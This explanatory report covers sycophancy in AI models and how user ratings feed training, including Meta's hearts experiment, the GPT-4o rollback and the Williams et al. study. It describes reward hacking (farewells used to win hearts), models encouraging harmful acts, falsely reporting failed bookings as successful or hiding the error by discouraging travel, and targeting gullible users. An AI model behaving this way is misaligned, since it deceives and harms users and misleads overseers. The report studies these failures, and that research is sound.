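Objections helped much less in *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026), which used short factual questions and separated the objection from any answer the user supplied with it. A bare "I think that's wrong" unsettled right answers but rarely corrected wrong ones. One test used 81 wrong answers that the open model Qwen2.5-7B had already kept when asked again. Asking again after that corrected two of them, and starting a new chat corrected none. Supplying the correct answer corrected between 75 and 95 per cent, depending on the wording. Supplying a plausible wrong answer turned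 many right answers wrong.

Objections probably had a better chance of correcting errors on Lee's questions, because a model can reason through four options but can't work out a name it never learned. Praise had little effect in Tran's experiment. When the user said "Yes, that's correct" to a wrong answer and asked for it again, the model almost always repeated the error.

Larger models differ in which objections change their answers. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They compared each conversation containing an objection with an otherwise identical one without it, because models sometimes change an answer when simply asked again. On moral questions, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often when the user stated the opposite view with some confidence, but only 5 points more often when the user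 hesitantly disputed the verdict without offering another. The increases were 13 and 22 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, and very small for Claude Opus 5.

Huang and Zhang also gave six of the models arithmetic problems, which let the researchers distinguish correcting a mistake from giving in to the user. When the user stated the opposite answer, Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones, usually without writing out a new calculation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to redo the calculation. When nobody objected, 15 per cent of its replies contained written working, but under most of the polite objections 70 to 91 per cent did, and 85 to 94 per cent of the replies with working ended on the right answer. A user who can't check a changed answer can at least check whether the reply includes new working.

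## How do clicks from many users reach later models?

When a user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the company usually receives the conversation along with the rating. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all reserve the right to train on a rated conversation, even when the user has opted out of training.

### What a click hands over

According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, as it stood in August 2026, people who have opted out of training can still click thumbs up or thumbs down, but if they do, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation.

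Google's opt-out is a setting named Keep activity. According to the 26 October 2026 version of the privacy questions and answers accompanying Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, turning the setting off keeps future chats out of training unless the user sends feedback. If the user does, Google collects the feedback and the full contents of the user's chats from the last 24 hours, including uploaded files and data from connected apps. Trained staff review this material, and Google keeps it for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account.

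Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years, together with any custom styles or preferences. The five-year period took effect on 8 October 2025, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. Anthropic removes the link to the user's ID before using the feedback, according to its undated article *Is my data used for model training?*. It leaves out raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, unless the user copied that content into the chat. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, quotes a clause in Anthropic's consumer terms under which the company will train on material that a user gives feedback on, "even if you opt out".

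Someone who has opted out and asks about a medical problem could therefore release the whole exchange by rating one reply. Typing "not helpful" into the chat just sends an ordinary message, which presumably would not release the exchange.

These terms set out what the companies may do, but they don't prove that any particular rating reaches a model. Some ratings certainly have. Cooper and Zafiroglu note in *Constraining Participation* (2024) that OpenAI used ChatGPT users' reports of false statements, along with extra labelled comparisons, to train reward models for GPT-4, which made GPT-4 less prone to inventing facts than GPT-3.5. Frik, Bernd and colleagues write in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) that thumbs ratings also contributed to the overly flattering GPT-4o update of 2025.

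### Who clicks, and what they are judging

Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release. They sought people who had given feedback, so their figures don't show what share of all users give it. Among respondents, 76 per cent had used the thumbs buttons, 63 per cent had rated a regenerated reply against the original, and 29 per cent had written a comment. Just over half of those who had used the thumbs buttons said they did so about half the times they used ChatGPT, or more often.

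In Meta's assistant, by contrast, users put a heart on about one reply in a thousand. The two figures come from different products and count different things, but together they suggest that a small minority of users supplies most of the ratings.

More than three quarters of the respondents were aged 18 to 34, and 63 per cent were men. Forty-one per cent had used AI or data science tools before ChatGPT, and 21 per cent worked or had worked in the field. This skew comes partly from recruitment, since the researchers advertised on programming forums as well as on a general survey platform. But daily users were also somewhat more likely than others in the sample to have used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons.

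The survey asked only the 152 people who had written comments why they had done so. Their most common reason was to contribute to AI development, followed by commenting on their own use, reporting bugs and suggesting features. Social or ethical concerns came last. Only 11 per cent had heard back from OpenAI. Among the 78 respondents who had not used any of these features, the most common reason was not knowing about them.

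Frik and colleagues inspected 40 popular products with generative AI features and found that 32 asked for feedback. Nearly all of those asked for negative feedback, but requests for positive feedback were much rarer or asked for less detail. Most products did not indicate what would happen to the feedback, who would see it or what other data would be sent with it. When a form did explain this, the explanation often appeared only after the user had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down, when some products had already sent the vote.

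The four researchers, two of whom work at eBay, also watched 13 eBay users try a prototype feedback form for the company's products. Participants disagreed about whether the thumbs referred to the text the AI had produced or to the feature as a whole. Some who had to report a serious problem, such as harmful content, looked for another way to do it because they saw the thumbs as a simple vote. This distorts the data, because a thumbs-down meant for the whole feature is attached to one reply that may have been fine, and the worst replies may get no thumbs-down at all.

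### Learning from one reply at a time

A reward model usually learns from pairs of replies to the same message, so any preference must be due to differences between the replies. With a click, a user rates only one reply, and the next click comes from a different person rating a reply to a different message. If people tend to click after a pleasant chat, the reward model may learn to recognise pleasant chats.

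Developers can still train a reward model on such data by having it predict the click. The model computes a score $r$ for each reply, and the same curve as in the paired method turns the score into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-r}}$$

The curve now takes one score instead of the difference between two, and $p$ is the predicted chance that the user liked the reply. Training then compares this prediction with what the user did, using a penalty known as binary cross-entropy:

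$$L = -\big[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\big]$$

The label $y$ is 1 if the user liked the reply and 0 if not, so only one of the two terms counts for any reply. For a reply the user liked, the penalty is 0.11 if the reward model had predicted a 90 per cent chance of that, and 2.30 if it had predicted 10 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to minimise the average penalty.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, tested how much accuracy a reward model loses when it is trained on single rated replies instead of pairs. They took a public set of paired comparisons from Anthropic, discarded one reply from each pair at random and labelled the other good or bad. A reward model trained on these labels was only about 3 per cent less accurate at picking the preferred reply in new pairs than one trained on the full pairs, and the gap shrank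 with more examples.

This test had more complete feedback than an assistant normally gets. Every reply had a label, and each label came from a person who had compared two replies. Users normally see only one reply and don't rate it.

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) does without the reward model and trains the assistant on the labels directly. As Kongsilp notes in *Learning through Discernment* (2026), it needs only a yes or no for each reply. The name refers to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who argued that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to some reference point. KTO borrows that idea by comparing the model in training with a frozen copy of itself from before training. For a message $x$ and a reply $y$, it computes

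$$s = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} - z\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model now gives to the reply and $\pi_0$ is the probability from the frozen copy. The reference point, $z$, is roughly the average of that logarithm over the model's own replies, and $\beta$ sets the scale. A positive $s$ means that training has made this reply more likely by more than the usual amount. With $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, the loss is

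$$L = \begin{cases} w_{+}\,\big(1-\sigma(s)\big) & \text{if the user liked the reply} \\ w_{-}\,\sigma(s) & \text{if the user disliked it} \end{cases}$$

Minimising this loss makes liked replies more likely and disliked ones less likely. The developer can set the weights $w_+$ and $w_-$ to compensate for an uneven mix of likes and dislikes, or to make a dislike count for more than a like.

With a weight of 1, raising $s$ from 0 to 2 for a liked reply cuts the loss from 0.50 to 0.12, but raising it to 4 lowers the loss by only another 0.10. The curve is just as flat when $s$ is very negative, so a label that contradicts what the model has learned from most of the other data has little influence. This gives some protection against mistaken clicks, but KTO can also learn little from unusual replies whose labels are right. With binary cross-entropy, by contrast, confident wrong predictions produce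 the strongest corrections.

### Meta's experiment with hearts

Han and colleagues at Meta studied the whole process from users' clicks to the live assistant. People using Meta AI can hold a finger on a reply and choose a heart, and about 0.1 per cent of replies receive one. The researchers preferred hearts to thumbs-up partly because hearts correlated more strongly with people coming back. New users whose share of hearted replies was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8 per cent higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5 per cent for thumbs-up. This may only mean that people who already like the product both click more and return more.

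Their training set held a million replies, each with up to ten turns of the preceding conversation. Of these, 100,000 had received a heart, a much larger share than in real traffic, so that the model had enough hearted examples to learn from. The other 900,000 had not. A correct answer that someone used without reacting to it therefore had the same label as a useless one.

The finished reward model scored a random hearted reply higher than a random unhearted one 85 per cent of the time. It predicted overall changes in hearts even better. The researchers used it to score replies from ten versions of Meta's assistant to the same 10,000 messages, then compared each version's average score with the change in hearts when real users tried it. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten versions, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.8 to 0.99 by the usual approximation, but even 0.8 would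 help a company decide what to release.

However, the reward model was poor at distinguishing true replies from false ones. It also gave low scores to some justified refusals, because people seldom put a heart on a refusal. Filtering such cases out of the training data hardly helped, so the researchers countered the problem with a separate reward model for safety.

They then trained three versions of an assistant, all starting from a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. For each message the model wrote four replies, and training made the highest-scoring one more likely. In all three versions, the score gave a weight of 0.7 to a helpfulness reward model and 0.3 to a safety reward model, both based on annotators' comparisons, so the versions differed only in the weight on hearts. Each version then answered at least a million messages from real users.

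| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in the rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies in the safety test | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The aggressive version's 28 per cent rise was small in absolute terms, from about 1,000 hearts per million replies to 1,280. The moderate version gained about 97 per million. Han and colleagues calculated that chance alone would produce a difference as large as the moderate one about 3 times in 100. Their calculation treats every message as independent, although they assigned users, not messages, to versions, and one enthusiastic user can leave many hearts. The moderate gain is therefore less reliable than it looks,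 but the aggressive gain is large enough to be fairly certain.

The researchers report a drop in helpfulness of 4 per cent for the moderate version and 16 per cent for the aggressive one. These percentages mean little, because the score's zero point is arbitrary, but the formula for paired comparisons can convert the drops into preference rates. If the scores are on their original scale, the aggressive version's drop of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the baseline's reply about 56 per cent of the time. They would prefer it to the moderate version's reply about 52 per cent of the time. On prompts designed to provoke unsafe replies, the rate of such replies rose by a little over one percentage point in both versions.

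For users, the main change was in tone. Replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, while their length stayed within 2 per cent of the baseline's. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where people had already given most of their hearts.

The model also learned to say goodbye. Users often put a heart on the last message of a pleasant conversation, so in the training data a reply containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average reply to have a heart. The farewell was a sign that the conversation had gone well, not the cause, but the reward model could not distinguish the two. The aggressive version began to produce endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" when the user was not leaving. When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, it said goodbye each time. This is reward hacking, which means raising the training score in ways that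 do not serve what the score was meant to measure.

Han and colleagues saw such repeated farewells only in the aggressive version and considered the moderate one a healthy balance. But in their counts, more than half of the increase in "bye" had already appeared at the moderate weight, and both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. This would hurt users who needed one more question to reach a useful answer, and the harm would not show up in a count of hearts.

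### The weight of one click

Each hearted reply was one of a million examples in Meta's training set. Meta raised the share of hearted replies from 0.1 to 10 per cent, which made each of them roughly 110 times as likely to enter the set as a reply without a heart. But at one heart per thousand replies, collecting 100,000 hearts takes about 100 million replies, and all of those hearts influence the same reward model. The hearts predicted by that model then accounted for 9 per cent of the total weight in the moderate version and 23 per cent in the aggressive one.

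No user can therefore expect a later model to reflect their own ratings. Later models reflect patterns shared by a great many clicks, whether or not anyone intended them, as with the farewells. Someone who always rewards short answers will have no visible effect if most other people reward long ones, and will get the same longer answers as everybody else. Coordinated clicking can affect later models because it creates a shared pattern on purpose.

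### Models that learn from a single user

One person's verdicts could affect a model far more if it served only that person. Kongsilp tried this with two open models, of 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights, that are small enough to run on a phone or laptop. Each night, training leaves the original weights fixed and adjusts a small set of added weights, called an adapter, using the model's attempts from that day that a judge accepted as good. Kongsilp ran 127 trials, lasting from two weeks to a year, with computer programs acting as the user.

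Most of the trials took place in a simulated online shop, where the smaller model had to find and buy what the user asked for. It did 30 tasks a day and was regularly tested on tasks it had never practised, scored out of 100. Before training it scored about 13. When the judge was given the true outcome of each attempt, the score rose to 62 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own work, the average score reached 55 after a week but had fallen to 27 by day 14.

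The judge most like a thumbs button took the user's stated verdict at face value. It accepted at most seven attempts per trial in two weeks, all of them real successes. Three of the five trials still reached scores between 54 and 61, while the other two stayed below 20. A few verdicts can therefore change a personal model greatly. But successful training mostly taught the model the simple skill of completing a purchase instead of browsing the shop until it ran out of steps, and hardly improved its choice of products.

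Wrong verdicts had just as much influence. Kongsilp made the simulated users' manners more human, so some thanked the assistant for a failed attempt. One shopper wanted loafers, got nothing, thanked the assistant warmly for trying and left. A separate model that turned users' words into verdicts gave this reaction the top score. In three of five trials, the assistant trained on one to three such failures on the first night, and its own score was 3 or lower the next day and never recovered.

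Real people react in this way too, as P3 did with her "helpful" in the search for the exit door.

Kongsilp then rebuilt the component that read users' reactions so that it first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. After two weeks, four of five trials scored between 53 and 60. But clear approval was rare, and the assistant got only about two new lessons a day. By day 60 those four trials had fallen to between 9 and 22 for reasons Kongsilp could not establish, although nearly everything they had learned from was a real success.

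Careful reading of reactions cannot help when the user doesn't know what happened. In a second set of tests, the model worked in customer service, and the result of each request was recorded in a database that the simulated customer could not see. One customer wanted all their booked flights cancelled. The agent failed to do this, but the customer didn't know, answered "C'est parfait" and thanked it. Eighty per cent of the conversations that the reader accepted as successes were failures. The share of test tasks that the larger model completed fell from 23 per cent to 4 per cent in a month. Training on true outcomes also lowered its score, to 13 per cent, so training on failures mistaken for successes may not explain the whole fall.

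Blind people who use an app to read a control panel are often in that customer's position. If they thank the app for a confident but wrong reading, training a model on their reactions would reward the mistake.

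## What goes wrong when a model is trained on users' approval?

Training on approval makes a model produce more of whatever users approve of, which can include flattery and answers with failures they haven't noticed. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because the update had made the model too agreeable. The company thinks training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was probably part of the cause.

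### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. The company changed the system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

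OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its fuller account of 2 May explains that OpenAI trains its models on a mix of reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and newer data with a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

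Suppose, for example, that the primary signal scores a frank reply 1 point above a flattering one, and two changes each favour the flattering reply by 0.6 points. Either change alone leaves the frank reply ahead by 0.4 points, but together they put the flattering reply ahead by 0.2 points, and training starts to favour it. Testing each change separately would not reveal the problem.

OpenAI is cautious about how much each change contributed. It describes user feedback as "likely amplifying the shift", and it found cases where memory made sycophancy worse but no evidence that memory does so in general. Later evidence that memory increases sycophancy is stronger. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) tested 14 models with a matching profile of the user placed directly before the question. The profile added 7 percentage points to the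 rate of inappropriate agreement, their term for going along with something the model should have corrected, qualified or resisted.

Users' choices between replies may also have shaped GPT-4o. In *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a Wall Street Journal report by Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) quoted on the personal site ziyunli, people involved in the training describe a method called "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT showed users pairs of replies millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on their choices. Some staff had warned that relying too heavily on such signals could make the model unsafe. The report is about GPT-4o in general, so it doesn't show how the thumbs signal affected the model in April.

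OpenAI had tested the update before release, but none of the tests measured sycophancy. The model did well on automated tests of behaviour. The safety tests mostly covered harm done by malicious users rather than harm to ordinary ones. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI then gave the model to a small number of users and launched the update because they seemed to like it, a decision it now calls wrong.

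The trial was a poor check for flattery. OpenAI's trials measure thumbs ratings, choices between replies and patterns of use, and the company had just trained the model to earn better thumbs ratings. If flattery raises those ratings, it also improves the trial's results.

### How much of the sycophancy comes from users?

On average, people only slightly prefer agreeable replies. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a model to rate the replies that people had preferred and rejected on a seven-step scale, from strongly challenging the user to explicitly validating what the user said. In Chatbot Arena, where users vote between the replies of two models, the preferred reply was more agreeable in 28 per cent of pairs and less agreeable in 20 per cent. The rest were ties. In Community Alignment, a collection of judgements from annotators in five countries, the difference was only 1.5 percentage points.

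Much of this preference is harmless, because the user was often right. But when Chatbot Arena users made a moral or interpersonal claim that the researchers' grader classed as invalid, the difference grew to 23 points in favour of the more agreeable reply. In Community Alignment, it was 2 points in favour of the less agreeable one. Chatbot Arena is more like a thumbs button than Community Alignment is, since its users vote on their own conversations. They also preferred agreement more strongly when the stakes were higher.

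Even a weak preference can have a large effect, because training keeps adjusting the model towards whatever scores higher. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses an idealised case in which the reward model has learned from unlimited comparisons. In that case, sycophancy comes from people's preferences rather than from errors in predicting them, so collecting more of the same ratings wouldn't remove it.

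Sycophancy also has sources other than users' ratings. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured it at each stage of training in three small open models (SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3). Their three tests covered giving up correct answers, echoing users' opinions and protecting users' self-image. Before any training on preferences, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92 per cent of what they were afterwards. Training on preferences raised sycophancy in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

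Most of the tendency came from earlier training on ordinary text and on example conversations that developers had chosen. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choices of data may contribute more than people's preferences do. Their result doesn't rule out the thumbs signal as a cause of sycophancy in GPT-4o, because the models they studied learned from published collections of preferences and not from clicks in a live product. But it suggests that a company could stop using thumbs and still have a sycophantic model.

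### An experiment with users who reward harm

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tests what a model learns when its training rewards only users' ratings. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. Other models played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers then trained the model with KTO, using the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up examples and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down examples. They repeated the process with new conversations from the updated model.

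The conversations were of four kinds, each with its own temptation.

| Conversation | What earned a good rating | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful habit or plan | Encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Help with a booking | Not mentioning that the booking tool had failed | Claim success, carry on as if nothing had happened, or talk the user out of booking |
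| Advice about a risky action | A good experience after taking the action | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users took it |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The model learned these behaviours within a few rounds of training, and they became more extreme as training continued. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking about selling medicine from the pharmacy. The trained model called the plan clever and explained how to keep anyone from noticing. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion weights showed the same pattern.

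At first, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. This is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would prefer honest advice, so the researchers repeated those conversations with a mix of users. Some were "gameable", which meant they rewarded harmful encouragement, and notes in the context described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The others rewarded good advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while treating everyone else properly. Such a small group can matter because only the top-rated sixteenth of conversations count as positive examples. If the gameable users all gave top ratings, their conversations could make up almost a third of those examples.

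The model could tell the groups apart without a note about gullibility. In one variant, with equal numbers of each, the groups differed only in that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to use the colour. In another variant, the opening messages were identical, so the model could use only the rest of the conversation to distinguish them. There it behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent of those with the others.

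Standard tests were poor at detecting this. Scores on published tests for sycophancy and toxic language often hardly changed, and when 2 per cent of users were gameable, the scores matched the original model's. A test will miss behaviour that appears only with vulnerable users if it doesn't include those users or the cues that identify them.

### What safety training and filters fixed

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix examples of safe behaviour into each round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, even when the examples made up three quarters of the data. It did improve the model's scores on the published tests, which made the model look safer than it was.

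Their second remedy was to have GPT-4o mini check the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. The filters often reduced the harm, but no single version worked best in every setting. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter caught most of the harmful examples, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the model from claiming that a failed booking had succeeded, but the model learned to discourage users from booking at all, for instance by asking whether they were sure they wanted to travel in such weather. This is harder for users to detect than a missing ticket, which they would eventually notice, because they might never suspect that the advice about the weather was hiding a software error.

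The experiment shows what training on ratings can do when harmful replies earn the best ratings, but not how often real people rate replies that way. Williams and colleagues concede that some of their set-ups are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails and risky actions that reliably turn out well. They argue that this matters less if a few vulnerable users are enough to teach a model harmful behaviour. But the 2 per cent were a share of people in therapy-style conversations, not of all users, and the simulated users rated every reply. Real users rate far fewer replies, and companies combine their ratings with rewards for accuracy and safety.

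Ratings from real users provide some support for the concern. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks at thumbs ratings of Claude in conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning a risk of distorting what users believe, what they value or how they act. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up than the average for all conversations, so a model trained on those ratings alone would have some incentive to produce more such conversations. The ratings come only from people who chose to click, and they don't show whether those people were still satisfied later.

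### Why Meta uses thumbs only to rank replies

Meta found problems with approval signals in a product used by millions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta wanted people to use the characters more often and for longer. The main reward came from trained annotators who compared replies. The team also trained models to predict user actions, such as giving a thumbs-up or a heart, or writing again within ten minutes.

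In a small study, the predictions of thumbs-up and of continued conversation largely agreed with the annotators' preferences. But Nie and colleagues found four biases in the user signals:

- Users often give no rating to a clarifying question and save their thumbs-up for the final answer, so the predictions favour long answers over questions.
- Users often click at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so the predictions favour flattery. This is the same pattern that taught Meta's assistant to say "bye" in the company's experiment with hearts.
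- The balance of positive and negative ratings differs between uses, such as romantic role-play and making images. A reward model can therefore predict the rating by recognising the use, without judging the reply.
- The predictions depend too much on how satisfied the user seemed earlier in the conversation, and too little on the latest reply.

Comparing several replies to the same message reduces the harm from the last two biases, because all the replies share a topic and a history. It doesn't help with the first two. If one reply is a useful question and another is a flattering goodbye, the predictions will favour the goodbye.

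The team's twelfth version, V12, was also a clear failure. A reward model trained on users' conversations scored V12's replies higher than the previous version's 70.7 per cent of the time, compared with 50 to 65 per cent for successful versions. A second reward model, trained on conversations with internal testers, scored V12's replies higher only 43.7 per cent of the time. When real users tried V12, the depth of their use fell by 2.9 per cent and the number of users barely changed. Emoji had also become much more common in V11 and V12.

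Nie and colleagues describe this as overfitting. Training had pushed the model towards replies unlike those the reward model had learned from, and the reward model's scores for such replies were less reliable. They don't show that predicted thumbs caused the failure, but they cite the failure as one reason for limiting the use of those predictions. They also decided to keep a new version's win rate below 65 per cent, because a model with an unusually high win rate is more likely to have exploited the reward model than to have improved.

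Meta no longer uses predicted thumbs as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. Instead, a model writes several candidate replies to a user's message, and the predictions contribute to the scores that rank them. The best candidate becomes a training example if its score is high enough. Choosing the best of $k$ candidates makes any particular reply at most $k$ times as likely as it would be if the model wrote only one. Reinforcement learning has no such fixed limit, because the model can move further towards high-scoring replies with every training step. Thumbs still influence Meta's models, but less strongly.

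The arrangement doesn't directly address sycophancy. V12 counted as a failure because people used it less, so a version that flattered people into chatting longer could have counted as a success. The share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45 to 60 per cent over the 15 versions, which Nie and colleagues treat as an improvement. Their main measures of reply quality include refusals, preachiness and emoji, but not whether the model agreed with false claims.

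### What user feedback is good for

Despite these failures, companies have good reasons to collect ratings. An annotator who reads someone else's conversation may not know what that person needed, and prepared tests cover only the problems developers thought of. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. This kind of feedback probably contributed to the problem with the GPT-4o update, but it also helped reveal it, as one of the signals the company monitored in the two days before it decided to withdraw the update.

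Messages from real users are useful for training even without a rating. Nie and colleagues trained one model on recent messages and another on messages from the time of earlier versions. The model trained on recent messages increased the depth of use by 10.6 per cent compared with the other.

User ratings are most dangerous when a model is trained to maximize them. A developer who reads a sample of replies that users rated thumbs-down can tell false statements from unwelcome truths, but a reward model trained on the same clicks gives both low scores unless something else in the training separates them.

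### What has changed since April 2025

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to treat serious faults in a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user trials look good. It also said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction and consider letting volunteers try some updates early. Of these changes, the new tests most directly address what was missing in April. Long-term satisfaction is a better goal than immediate clicks, but people can stay satisfied with wrong advice.

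Experts told Fortune (2025) that there was no easy fix and that targeted changes might bring only small improvements. OpenAI's own figures for GPT-5, a later model, show larger ones. PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, an October 2026 article on a Hungarian news site, reports that the share of sycophantic replies in targeted tests fell from 14.5 per cent with GPT-4o to under 6 per cent with GPT-5. In early real-world use, excessive agreement fell by 69 per cent among free users and 75 per cent among paying ones. It isn't clear from these figures which of OpenAI's changes was responsible.

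Sycophancy still varies by subject. Willison quotes a 2026 Anthropic study of people asking Claude for personal guidance, in which an automatic classifier found sycophantic behaviour in 9 per cent of conversations overall, 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality. The rates in these two areas may be higher partly because the model often has only one side of the story or no agreed facts to rely on.

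Researchers have proposed changes to training itself. One is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with the user:

$$r' = r - \lambda A$$

Here $r$ is the original reward, $A$ measures agreement and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* calls this approach relatively straightforward if agreement can be measured reliably, but leaves open whether it would sacrifice other benefits of the training. The penalty also applies when the user is right. To avoid that, $A$ would have to count only inappropriate agreement, which requires knowing whether the user's claim is true. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest changing the data instead, by recruiting more representative annotators and making sure that agreement isn't rewarded most in the cases that call for correction.

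A model can also become too resistant to its users. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that reducing users' influence on a model can make it less reliable if it also loses the ability to learn from what they say. The man who questioned the price of the dog bed gave good evidence of a mistake, and a model trained to keep its answer when challenged might have repeated the wrong price.

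Developers can change a model's instructions faster than they can retrain it, as OpenAI's Sunday-night fix showed, but the wording matters. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) found that telling six models not to be sycophantic reduced sycophancy moderately but sometimes increased it. Having the models consider how they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite nearly eliminated it, and the models still responded to real evidence. Before accepting a reply that agrees with them, users can try the same thing by asking how the model would have answered the opposite suggestion.

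Companies also face pressure in the other direction. Some users begged OpenAI to keep GPT-4o, Fortune (2026) reported in February. The company said it had taken feedback about GPT-4o's warmth into account when developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users choose a "friendly" style and adjust the model's warmth and enthusiasm. Offering this choice is safer than making every user's assistant more flattering, provided that a warmer tone doesn't also make the assistant agree with users more. But it might, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues which found that training models to be warmer can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

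OpenAI also still wants to use approval signals. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that chief executive Sam Altman called for "better use of user signals" in a December 2025 memo to staff, and it expects more sycophancy as a result. In autumn 2026, OpenAI updated its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version broadly similar to the old one and objects that many of its new examples are too easy to teach a model what to do in hard cases. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, but OpenAI's release process included no test of whether GPT-4o was following it.

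## How precisely do assistants follow requests about style?

Assistants usually change a text in the direction the user asks for, but often by the wrong amount, and they tend to change other things too. Someone who asks for a more formal letter will probably check the tone but may not notice that the sentences have become harder to read.

### Measuring a change of style

In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) had models rewrite texts and scored each text on four scales before and after the rewrite. They computed the scores with fixed rules, so the scores don't depend on another model's judgement.

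| Scale | What it measures | Value at 0 | Value at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading difficulty | Length of sentences and words, as a US school grade | 2.8 | 12.9 |
| Formality | Nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles, against pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections | 40.4 | 69.1 |
| Word variety | How far the text runs, on average, before its words become too repetitive | 44.8 | 128.5 |
| Length | Number of words | 78 | 1,509 |

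The range from 0 to 1 covers the middle 95 per cent of about 8,300 news articles, Reddit posts, extracts from novels and television recaps. The formula for reading difficulty, known as the Flesch–Kincaid grade, is:

$$\text{grade} = 0.39 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

Each text is then a point with four coordinates. Let $z_0$ be the original text, $z^*$ the text the user asked for and $\hat z$ the text the model wrote. The steering error is the distance between the last two:

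$$E = \lVert z^* - \hat z \rVert$$

Chang and colleagues split this error into two parts. If $u$ is an arrow of length 1 pointing from the original towards the target, the parts are:

$$M = \frac{\lvert (z^* - \hat z)\cdot u \rvert}{\lVert z^* - z_0 \rVert} \qquad\qquad O = \frac{\lVert (\hat z - z_0) - \big((\hat z - z_0)\cdot u\big)\,u \rVert}{\lVert \hat z - z_0 \rVert}$$

Miscalibration, $M$, is the amount by which the model overshot or fell short, as a share of the change requested. Orthogonality, $O$, measures side effects, or changes the user did not ask for. It compares the sideways part of the text's movement with the whole movement, so it is 0 if the text moved only along the requested line and 1 if it moved entirely sideways.

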